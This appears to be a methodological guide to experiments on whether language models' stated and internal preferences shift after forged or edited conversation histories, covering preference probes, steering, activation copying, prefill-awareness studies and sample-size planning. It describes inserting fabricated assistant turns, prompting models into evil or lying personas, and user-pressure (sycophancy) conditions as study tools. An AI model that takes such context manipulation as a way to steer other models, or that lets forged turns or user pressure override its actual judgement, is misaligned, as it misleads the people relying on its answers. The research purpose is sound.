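A *probe* is a simple classifier or formula trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, built one for preferences between tasks in two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. The models chose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful ones. Following the method of Mazeika and colleagues, the researchers used these choices to calculate a utility for each task, which is higher the more reliably the model picks that task over others. They then recorded the activations x at the end of each task's prompt and fitted

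û = w·x + b,

where û is the predicted utility, w a list of weights and b a constant. The weights also define a direction in the model's activations, which they call the preference vector.

To use such a probe on the choice between the harbour poem and the rental contract, the experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Have the model choose between many pairs of tasks in fresh sessions, in both orders, and calculate a utility for each task.
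2. Record the activations at the end of a prompt that contains one task and no history. Fit the probe on most of the tasks.
3. Test the probe on the remaining tasks, including some from topics that the fitting left out entirely.
4. Without refitting the probe, place an edited history before the same prompts and read the probe at the same point. Assign the recorded choice at random.
5. In separate branches, ask the model which task it prefers and have it choose one.

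The experimenter should read the probe before the model answers, because afterwards the probe might just be reading the answer.

The predictions from Gilg and colleagues' probes correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen for unseen tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 for unseen topics. But a probe could do well just by detecting what a task is about. Assistants tend to avoid harmful requests, for example, so detecting harmful content would be enough to predict many choices. To check for this, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers. This formula predicted the utilities less well than either probe, and the gap was wider for unseen topics.

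### Reading the probe after an edited history

Let G be the probe's score for the poem minus its score for the contract. The record's effect on the probe is half the difference in G between a record of "poem" and a record of "contract". G is in units of utility, so the size of its changes can't be compared directly with changes in log-odds.

| What moves towards the record | What it supports | What else could explain it |
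|---|---|---|
| The statement and the probe | The history changed how the model rates the tasks in this conversation | The probe reads the stance in the text |
| Only the statement | The model describes itself from the record, or agrees with the user, without rating the tasks differently | The probe misses the change |
| Neither | A stored preference outweighs the record | The model didn't recognise the record as its own |

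If only the probe moves, either the change didn't reach the model's answer or the probe was reading the text.

Self-inference could produce either of the first two results. A model might infer from the record that it likes contracts and then rate them more highly, or it might infer only how to describe itself. The later choice helps distinguish these cases, since a changed rating should affect what the model picks as well as what it says.

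Even if the model's stated attitude and the probe's reading both change, the stored preference hasn't changed, because the probe measures only how the model rates a task in its current context.

An unchanged probe score is informative only if the score would have changed had the rating changed. The experimenter can check this with an instruction that clearly changes the model's choices. When Gilg and colleagues added prompts such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The correlation was 0.86 for tasks of an unrelated kind, such as a maths problem about cheese.

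### What a moved probe may be reading

If the history contains the sentence "The contract is the better choice, because it rewards precision," the model's activations may encode that someone praised the contract when it then reads the contract prompt. A probe trained on fresh sessions may respond to this praise as well as to the model's own rating, because its training prompts contained no such praise and so never required it to distinguish the two.

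Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on task choices, but it also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. They cite Lu, Song and Wang (2025), who found a single direction in a smaller Qwen model that controls its answers about value, sentiment and truth. If a probe tracks approval this broadly, its scores could change after the model reads a persuasive essay, even if the model's preference stayed the same.

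The most useful control, as with the model's answers, is to attribute the text to another assistant. The ownership effect is how much more the activations shift when the text is presented as the model's own.

An internal ownership effect still wouldn't show that the model had inferred something about itself, because a probe's scores can change with the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on the same topics, each with a response already filled in. They recorded the probe's scores under the default assistant and again under a prompt that made the model play an evil character. The table shows the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

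| | Default assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Same formula on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe's preference score reversed and the encoder's did not, which is evidence that the probe measured more than a description of the task. But the encoder's score moved in the same direction, by about two fifths as much. The encoder doesn't choose tasks, so part of the change in the probe's score may reflect the wording of the conversation. In a separate test, the instruction "you must lie" reversed the encoder's scores for true and false statements.

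The experimenter can therefore read the probe while the model writes as Robin, the other assistant from the consistency test. If Robin's recorded choice shifts the probe's reading as much as the model's own does, a tendency to represent any character's tastes would explain both results.

### Whether probes hold across characters and conversations

A preference probe trained on one character only partly predicts another character's preferences. The evil character's utilities correlated with the default assistant's at −0.15, but the predictions of a probe trained on the default assistant correlated with them at +0.24. The positive correlation shows that the two characters share some internal representation of preference, but it is too weak for the probe to reliably predict which of two tasks the evil character would choose.

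The evidence is more mixed when the character comes from training rather than a prompt. Gilg and colleagues found that probes transferred between characters trained into Llama 3.1 8B, but transfer was essentially zero in both directions between the default Qwen assistant and a version trained to be sadistic. An experimenter who trains opposite preferences into two copies of a model therefore has to check the probe on each copy, or train a new one for each.

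A probe can also fail within a single conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* describes a probe that measures whether Gemma 3 27B represents an answer as factual. When the user announced "opposite day" and the transcript included a few reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed too. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day prompts, so that it had to work in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

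The improved probe's scores still reversed on questions related to a long role-played conversation, such as one about chakras, but stayed about the same on general science questions. The model's answers followed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

General questions are a useful check, and an experiment on preferences can include a similar one. After a history about poems and contracts, the experimenter should also read the probe on unrelated tasks, such as planning a hike or debugging a program. If the probe ranks those tasks as it did in fresh sessions, the longer context hasn't broken it. Its readings could still be wrong for the tasks that the history discusses, as seems to have happened with the probe for factual answers.

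Those reversals also occurred when another model had written the scripts replayed in the assistant's turns. They were much weaker when the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story at the user's request. This suggests that presenting a claim as the assistant's own view matters, but the stories and conversations had different text. Isolating the effect of presentation would require using the same passage in both.

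### From decoding to use

A probe can decode a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property when it answers. Similarly, an accountant could work out a shop's best-selling ice cream flavour from its receipts even if the owner never looks at them and orders the same flavours every week. To test whether the model uses the property, the experimenter has to change it in the activations and see whether the answer changes.

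In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) could decode how uncertain Llama 3.1 70B was about its next word, but steering the model along the corresponding directions barely changed that uncertainty. Steering along different directions, which tracked how surprising the previous word had been, did change it.

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the preference vector to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of the activations' average size, the chance that Gemma chose the task with the added vector rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The steering also worked when Gemma played six other characters, with the average chance rising from about 5% to 95%.

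The same approach produced no comparable swing in Qwen, even though Qwen's probe predicted its preferences more accurately. An accurate probe is therefore not a reliable sign that steering will work. In Gemma, steering also worked best at a different layer (23) from the one where the probe generalised best (32).

If steering has no effect, Qwen may still use the information in a form that simple steering doesn't reach, and Gilg and colleagues found that several unrelated directions can predict a model's preferences. If strong steering does have an effect, it may be because the model was pushed into a state that no ordinary conversation produces. A direction can also have opposite effects at different points in one conversation, as in the work on factual answers, so the experimenter should test the steering after the edited history as well as in fresh sessions.

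A more specific test is to cancel the change that the edited history caused. If the record lowers the probe's score for the poem by Δ, replace the activations x with

x′ = x + Δw / (w·w).

This returns the probe's score to its fresh-session value, because w·x′ = w·x + Δ. If the model then again chooses the poem as often as in fresh sessions, the change along this direction was necessary for the record's effect. If it still chooses the contract, the record must influence the choice in another way, perhaps through one of the other directions. A random change of the same size is a sensible control.

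### Copying activations between runs

The experimenter can also copy activations from a fresh-session run into an edited-history run, which doesn't require choosing a direction in advance. Both runs contain the same two task descriptions. The experimenter saves the activations for those descriptions from the fresh session, uses them to overwrite the matching activations as the model processes the edited-history run, and then lets the model answer.

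The record can change how the model represents the task descriptions only if it comes before them, because activations don't depend on later text.

Let L_fresh, L_edited and L_copied be the log-odds of choosing the poem in the fresh session, after the edited history, and after the edited history with the copied activations. The share of the record's effect that copying removes is

(L_copied − L_edited) / (L_fresh − L_edited).

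Suppose the model picks the poem 80% of the time in a fresh session, 60% after a record of "contract" and 76% after the copying. The log-odds are about 1.4, 0.4 and 1.15, so copying removes about three quarters of the record's effect. Most of that effect must then have passed through the representations of the two tasks. If copying instead removed none of the effect, the model probably used the record when it produced its answer, for example by repeating the recorded letter.

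Copying the last layer's activations at the final token always restores the fresh-session answer, but this result is trivial because the model computes the answer directly from those activations. The informative tests copy activations from earlier tokens and layers. The fresh run should also begin with neutral text of the same length as the edited history, so that the copied activations come from the same token positions.

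As with the probe, the experimenter should repeat the procedure with the record credited to another assistant, because an opinion from anyone might change how the model represents the tasks. Copying shows where the record has its effect, but not whether that effect depends on the record being credited to the model itself.

### Words the model did not choose

Steering can also test whether a model uses its earlier activations when it assesses its own past answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. When he forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically said it was an accident.

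Lindsey then repeated the test after adding a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations for the original sentence, which came before the forced reply. He got the pattern by recording the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason for thinking of bread.

He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding a pattern for the wrong word did not produce the same reduction, so the reduction wasn't simply the result of disturbing the model. Adding the right pattern after the forced reply didn't have a similar effect either. The reduction depended on the layer where the pattern was added and peaked slightly more than halfway through the model. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects. The paper's figure of about 20% comes from a different experiment,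 in which Opus 4.1 had to notice an added concept and name it.

The transcript is the same whether or not Lindsey adds the pattern. If the model judged its reply from the words alone, its answer would also be the same, so the earlier activations must have affected its answer.

It is less clear whether those activations represented an intention. The added pattern may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" would look like a natural reply from anyone. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly while associating it with bread. The experimenter could also present the exchange as Robin's and ask whether Robin meant to say "bread". If the pattern changes that answer just as much, the effect isn't specific to the model's judgement of itself.

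The result matters for edited histories because forging an answer doesn't change the activations before it. If the model tends to choose the poem, the activations before the forged answer "contract" may already reflect that tendency, and the model could use them to estimate how likely that answer was.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tested more ordinary preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie or blockbuster games. When an inserted answer went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual choice, the model said the answer wasn't its own in 9–35% of cases, depending on how the answer was inserted. It never said this about an answer it had actually given.

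After a forged earlier turn, Opus returned to its usual choice without disowning the forged one in 28% of cases, and disowned the forged choice without returning to its usual one in 4%, so disowning an answer and abandoning it are partly separate. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model disowned the text, while a conflict with its preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. The model's later choice is therefore a better measure of a stored preference than whether it disowns the text.

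### Follow-ups in open models

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat Lindsey's experiment on the same models. The closest follow-up, by Asvin G. and Lindsey, used Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but wrote the first words of its reply themselves: "Haggis is". They then had the model report whether someone else had written the start of its answer.

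In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected that someone else had supplied its answer, it gave a probability of 0.56–0.99 that this had happened. When the researchers replaced the cached activations for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the opposite test, which covered eight areas, replacing the activations led the model to disown its own answers in every area, at least with the right timing.

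The replacement worked even when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, so the model must have used the question's activations when it gave its verdict. They conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the replacement also changed what the question seemed to be about, and "Haggis is" is an unsurprising start to an answer about haggis. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on its plan or on its understanding of the question.

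Other replications test Lindsey's experiment on noticing added concepts, not the one on forced words. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that large open models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it, and often guess a common word such as "apple". Singh and colleagues used a prompt to push four open models towards a concept without altering their activations, and the models often reported an alteration anyway. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a smaller test with two concepts, reports failing to reproduce the effect.

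*Introspection or entropy?* extends the test to 14 open models and traces the shifts in their yes-or-no answers to how confident they were before the intervention. This is another case of the scale trap. Lindsey had checked that adding a concept didn't make Opus say "yes" to unrelated questions, but the same intervention can reverse a low-confidence "no" without changing a high-confidence one. The experiment on forced words is less vulnerable to this because it asks the same question after both the right and wrong patterns.

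### Uncertainty measured from the answer

Some measurements described as internal come from the probabilities of the model's answer. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, used these probabilities to study how models respond when new information contradicts their stated view. They first asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Some claims were clearly false, some exaggerated a real effect, and others were reasonable but too absolute.

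Each model then wrote a counterclaim to its own view. In a second prompt, the researchers showed the model its earlier rating, its reasoning and the counterclaim, and asked it to rate the original claim again. They credited the counterclaim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and gave it one of four levels of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. For each combination, they took the most common of ten answers.

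They scored the change as

TE = d(s₁ − s₀) / (a·e),

where s₀ and s₁ are the first and second ratings, a and e are the levels of authority and evidence from 1 to 4, and d is +1 or −1, chosen so that a move towards the counterclaim is positive. They call the score trust elasticity. It was close to zero for clearly false claims and usually higher for the others.

For Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also measured entropy, or how widely each model spread its probabilities over the seven ratings. They calculated how much the entropy changed after the counterclaim and how far the model's stated confidence exceeded the certainty implied by the entropy.

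| Correlation with the size of TE | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between stated and measured confidence | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Change in the spread of probabilities | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The larger correlation for each model was statistically significant, and Qi and Lerman interpret the table as showing two different profiles. But even the larger correlations account for less than 4% of the variation. With 192 combinations per model, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so the two correlations don't clearly differ for either model.

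The score makes the correlations harder to interpret. A two-point change in rating counts as 2 when an anonymous user cites a pilot study, but only 0.125 when the World Health Organization cites a large trial. A correlation with TE may therefore partly reflect which combination of source and study the model saw. Reporting the change in rating directly would avoid this.

The change in spread also comes from the same probabilities that determine the second rating, so it describes that rating in more detail but isn't independent evidence of what caused it. Qi and Lerman acknowledge that they found associations and did not test causes.

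The design could still help separate the explanations if it included two more versions of the second prompt. In the published version, the user's message tells the model that the earlier rating was its own. One new version would omit that rating and the reasoning behind it, and the other would attribute both to a different model. Comparing the three versions would show how much the earlier rating and reasoning affect the model's resistance to the counterclaim, and how much of that effect depends on telling the model that they are its own.

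## Combine the designs in one experiment

An experimenter with API access can run most of these designs together, using one set of task pairs and one final question. The protocol below measures choices, so it doesn't require essays or access to activations.

### The protocol

The experimenter starts with a large pool of task pairs from several unrelated topics, runs each pair in a few fresh sessions, and drops the pairs on which the model almost always gives the same answer. A record in favour of that answer could hardly raise its rate. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* used the opposite filter, keeping only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven paraphrases, because the inserted answers had to contradict firm preferences.

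Some pairs will pass this screening by luck, and their rates will shift in the next batch even without any history. The experimenter should therefore discard the screening sessions and measure S, the stored preference in log-odds, again in new sessions. Every remaining pair goes through all the arms below.

| Arm | What comes before the final question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Nothing | S |
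| Neutral history | An exchange that mentions both tasks and favours neither | Whether any history moves the choice |
| Another model's stance | A passage for the poem or the contract, credited to another model | C, content carry-over |
| The model's own stance | The same passages, credited to this model | C + O, where O is the ownership effect |
| User pressure | The neutral history, plus a hint that the user favours one task | P, sycophancy |
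| Related question | The four stance histories, followed by a different pair of tasks with relabelled options | Whether copying explains the shift |
| History removed | Nothing, after the program has deleted a stance history | Whether the choice returns to S |

All the arms except the related question end with the same message, which tells the model that both tasks are available and either is fine, then asks which it would rather do. The related question uses the same wording for its own pair of tasks and needs its own fresh-session baseline. That makes 14 cells.

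For each request, the software picks a cell at random, along with the order and letters of the options, until every cell is full. The model's answer never determines which stance goes into the record. Random selection also mixes the cells over time, so a change in the service affects all of them alike.

The passages should come from other sessions with the same model. In all four stance histories, the passage stays in the assistant's turn, and a sentence in the user's next message states who wrote it. Because the role tag doesn't change, O measures only the effect of the stated author. Before collecting data, the experimenter should check that each passage conveys the intended stance. *Prefill Awareness* had Claude Haiku 4.5 predict the final choice from each inserted text alone and dropped the texts for which its prediction was wrong.

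User pressure has its own arm because the user has to seem neutral in the others. If P is large, the stance prompts are worth rereading for accidental hints, since even a faint one could then matter.

In the related question, the creative task carries the recorded letter half the time, so copying can't produce a positive O.

Removing the history only tests the experimental setup, since a reset is nearly guaranteed. If the rate doesn't return to baseline, a memory feature or a conversation stored on the provider's server may still be supplying the old turns, or the model may have changed. Requests without the history should go through the same program that builds the edited histories, throughout data collection.

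### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the model chooses between the harbour poem and the rental contract, and the experiment gives these rates:

| Earlier stance | Poem chosen | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh session) | 80% | 1.386 |
| Contract, credited to another model | 70% | 0.847 |
| Contract, credited to this model | 40% | −0.405 |

The other model's stance lowers the log-odds by 1.386 − 0.847, so C = 0.54. Crediting the same words to the model lowers them by a further 0.847 + 0.405, so O = 1.25. The whole shift is 1.79, and ownership accounts for 1.25 / 1.79, or about 70% of it. (In percentage points the share would be 30 out of 40, or 75%.)

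The stored preference still has a large effect. A model without one would choose the poem only 14% of the time after the same record, instead of 40%. So this model's answer would depend on both its weights and its history. The 70% is an upper limit on the effect of self-inference, because O can have other causes.

The additive model now makes two predictions that the experimenter can check. If the earlier stance favours the poem, the shifts should have the same size in the other direction:

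- credited to another model: 1.386 + 0.54 = 1.93, or about 87%
- credited to this model: 1.386 + 1.79 = 3.18, or about 96%

Suppose the second figure is 88% instead. The record would then have raised the log-odds by only 0.61, about a third as much as the opposite record lowered them. Records against a preference may have more effect than records for it, much as opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence more than supporting advice did. Alternatively, any earlier exchange may move the probability of the choice towards 50%, whichever option it favours.

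The neutral history distinguishes these explanations. If the rate stays near 80%, the two stances have unequal effects. If it falls to about 69%, halfway between the two records in log-odds, the presence of any history explains the miss. Each record then shifts the log-odds by 1.20, in opposite directions, and the 1.79 was too high because it included the effect of having a history.

If the additive model's predictions are off by the same amount for both authors' stances, the cause is probably the content or the history. If they are off only for the language model's own stance, the additive model is wrong about ownership.

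Pooling different pairs can distort the estimates even when the statistical model is right for each pair. Suppose the 80% is an average of pairs at 95% and pairs at 65%. A shift of −1.79 in log-odds on every pair would bring the average to about 50%. Converting the averages to log-odds would give a shift of only −1.39. The experimenter should therefore fit a logistic regression with a separate starting point for each pair.

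### How many answers to collect

For two cells with separate, independent answers, the usual formula for the number needed in each cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Distinguishing 70% from 40% takes about 40 answers per cell, and distinguishing 80% from 70% takes about 290. In the example, establishing that O exists takes far fewer answers than establishing that C does.

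Forty answers per cell is a bare minimum. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the normal approximation are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred data points. Measuring an effect also takes more answers than detecting it. With 290 independent answers in each of the three cells, the 95% interval for ownership's share of the shift would run from about 52% to 88%. With 40 per cell, it would cover almost every possible value.

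Repeated answers to one pair of tasks are not independent evidence about preferences in general. If the experimenter collects m answers per pair and two answers about the same pair have correlation ρ, the required number grows by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 answers per pair and ρ = 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 40 answers become about 270 (14 pairs), and the 290 become about 1,940 (98 pairs).

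Repeating the question for the same pair soon adds little information. Here, 20 answers about one pair carry as much information as three independent answers, and no number of repeats can carry more than 1/ρ, or 3.3. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by a language model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. With five answers per pair instead of 20, the harder comparison needs more pairs (128) but fewer answers in total (640).

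In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming exercises five times each under two prompts. The correlation between runs on the same exercise ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Treating all the runs as independent gave confidence intervals about half the correct width for a claim about new exercises, and about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99 alone.

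The same distinction applies to preferences. Someone who only wants to know about the harbour poem and the rental contract, in one fixed wording, can treat repeated answers as independent. The correlations for programming are probably too high to use for preferences, because models passed or failed most exercises on all five runs. A short pilot gives a better estimate. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two or three runs on half the exercises predicted the correlation in the other half to within about 0.1 on average.

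Using the same pairs in every cell makes up for much of this cost. Some pairs favour the poem strongly and others barely do, and this variation is noise when different cells contain different pairs. Subtracting the two cells' rates within each pair removes most of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the sample size for paired comparisons as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ².

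n is the number of pairs of tasks, K is the number of answers per pair in each cell, and δ is the difference to detect. Each σ² term is the average variance of repeated answers in one cell. ω² is the variance, across pairs, of the difference between the two cells' true rates. It shrinks as those rates become more strongly correlated.

Suppose the pairs' true rates in the 80% and 70% cells have a correlation of 0.8. With 20 answers per pair in each cell, the experiment then needs 29 pairs instead of 98. Using 39 pairs with ten answers each would work equally well and require 390 answers per cell rather than 580. To leave some margin, an experimenter might use 60 pairs with ten answers each, for a total of 8,400 short requests across the 14 cells.

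If the interface returns token probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first, using those probabilities instead of sampled answers removes the σ² terms. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute because it can increase the variance between questions. Miller shows that when the questions' true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, setting the temperature to zero rounds every rate to 0 or 1, which triples this variance.

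The analysis should use the same structure. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures and mixed-effects models to extend the paired test to several language models that answer the same questions. In this experiment, the cells take the place of the language models. A logistic mixed-effects model estimates C, O and P together, with a separate intercept for each pair and effects of the record that can vary between pairs.

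The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates sample sizes and includes a simulation for shared items. Its correlation setting is the fraction of items whose results are linked across two models, so the within-item ρ is not a valid value for it.

### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| Unnatural forged turns | The model comments on its earlier turn or disowns it, more in some cells than others |
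| Refusals dropped from the analysis | The cells have different numbers of usable answers |
| Ceiling effects | Fresh-session rates are already near 0% or 100% |
| An unvalidated model grader | Nobody has compared its labels with human labels in each cell |
| A silent model update | The fresh-session rate changes partway through |
| One topic standing for all preferences | The estimate changes a lot when one topic is left out |

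Software can make a forged turn look odd without the experimenter noticing. In *Prefill Awareness*, an evaluation program added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when reloading them. The tags were visible only in the raw requests, but Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue to who wrote the messages, and removing them changed its answers. The experimenter should therefore read a few raw requests from each cell. Questions about authorship should go in a separate branch, because warning models about inserted text made them more likely to abandon it and to mistake genuine turns for forged ones.

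Models can refuse at very different rates in different conditions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that Gemini refused 98% of questions about Swiss popular votes when they were brief and in German, but 13% when they came with full context. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) also found that missing answers varied by model and condition. If a model refuses mainly when a record contradicts a firm preference, the remaining answers will exaggerate the record's effect.

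A worst-case range shows how much refusals could change the result. Suppose that in the 40% cell, 20 of 100 requests end in refusal and 32 of the other 80 answers choose the poem. The poem's share is 32% if every refusal counts as "contract" and 52% if every refusal counts as "poem". If the 70% cell has no refusals, O lies between 0.77 and 1.60, so the ownership effect stays positive.

Missing answers can leave even the sign of a gap uncertain. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of whether models mimic a user's ideology, estimated a gap of 0.551 for Claude Haiku 5.5 when it coded missing answers as neutral, but the worst-case range ran from −0.045 to 1.146. Refusals are less likely to bias the comparison if they happen before questions are assigned to conditions. Nikeghbal and colleagues, for example, excluded questions for which a model refused to write a wrong argument, which removed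 the same questions from both authorship conditions.

When a rate is near its ceiling, converting to log-odds corrects the scale but doesn't make up for the lack of information. At 96%, 300 answers include only about 12 choices of the contract, and four more or four fewer would change the estimate by 0.3 to 0.4, most of the size of C in the example. This also limits the check on the additive model. With 290 independent answers per cell, the observed rate would have to fall to about 92% before it clearly differed from the predicted 96%.

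The main comparison needs no grader if the model is asked to name one task. Longer answers do need one, and a grader whose error rates differ between cells can create a false effect. Suppose the model's true rate of choosing the poem is 70% whether the stance came from this model or another, and the grader correctly labels 95% of choices of the contract. It also correctly labels 95% of choices of the poem when the stance came from another model, but only 75% when it came from this model, because those answers contain more hedging. The graded rates will be 68% and 54%, a gap of 14 points even though the true rates are equal.

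The standard correction uses a sample that both people and the grader have labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes. If q₁ is the share of true cases the grader recognises, q₀ the share of false cases it rejects and p the graded rate, the corrected rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Correcting each cell with its own error rates restores 70% in both. Correcting both with the first cell's rates gives 70% and 54%, which slightly widens the false gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case on biology questions in which using the same error rates for two models reversed the sign of the difference between them. People therefore need to label a sample from every cell.

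*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of sycophancy on medical questions, is a useful guide to the size of such a check. Two human raters labelled all 480 responses in its sample, which was split evenly between the grader's two verdicts. The kappa between their reconciled labels and the grader's was 0.866. Running the grader several times on each response can't replace this check, because its mistakes tend to repeat.

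*Model updates.* In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. Over about four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 in open-weight models that companies were hosting. No provider confirmed a change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, but either could affect an experiment.

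The same check adds almost no work to data collection, but it requires an interface that returns token probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. Where token probabilities are unavailable, the fresh-session and history-removed cells serve as a cruder check.

Sixty pairs that all contrast creative with practical writing provide about as much evidence as a few unrelated pairs, and closer to one than to sixty. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The experimenter should spread the pairs over many topics, cluster standard errors by topic and report the estimate with each topic left out in turn. Three or four topics are too few to justify a claim about the model's preferences in general, however many answers there are.

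### What to fix in advance

Requests to a model cost little, so an experimenter can try dozens of wordings and report only the one that worked. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether models' estimates shift towards irrelevant numbers, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis choices. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a selective researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

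Before the main run, the experimenter should write down and register:

- the exact model version, the access dates, the temperature and the reasoning settings
- every prompt and inserted passage, word for word
- the task pairs, the number of answers per cell and the rule for stopping
- the treatment of refusals, unreadable answers and retries
- the grader's version and prompt, and the plan for human labels
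- the main outcome, the statistical model and the result that would count against an ownership effect
- how many prompts and models the pilot tried, and what it found

O on the original question is the natural main outcome, and O on the related question tests for copying. C, P and the check on the additive model can be secondary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends stating in advance which tests share a correction for multiple comparisons, because the number of prompt and setting variants grows quickly. Holm's method, which *evalci* includes, is one such correction.

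The experimenter can still refine the prompts on one set of task pairs, then register the final version and run it on pairs that weren't used in the pilot.
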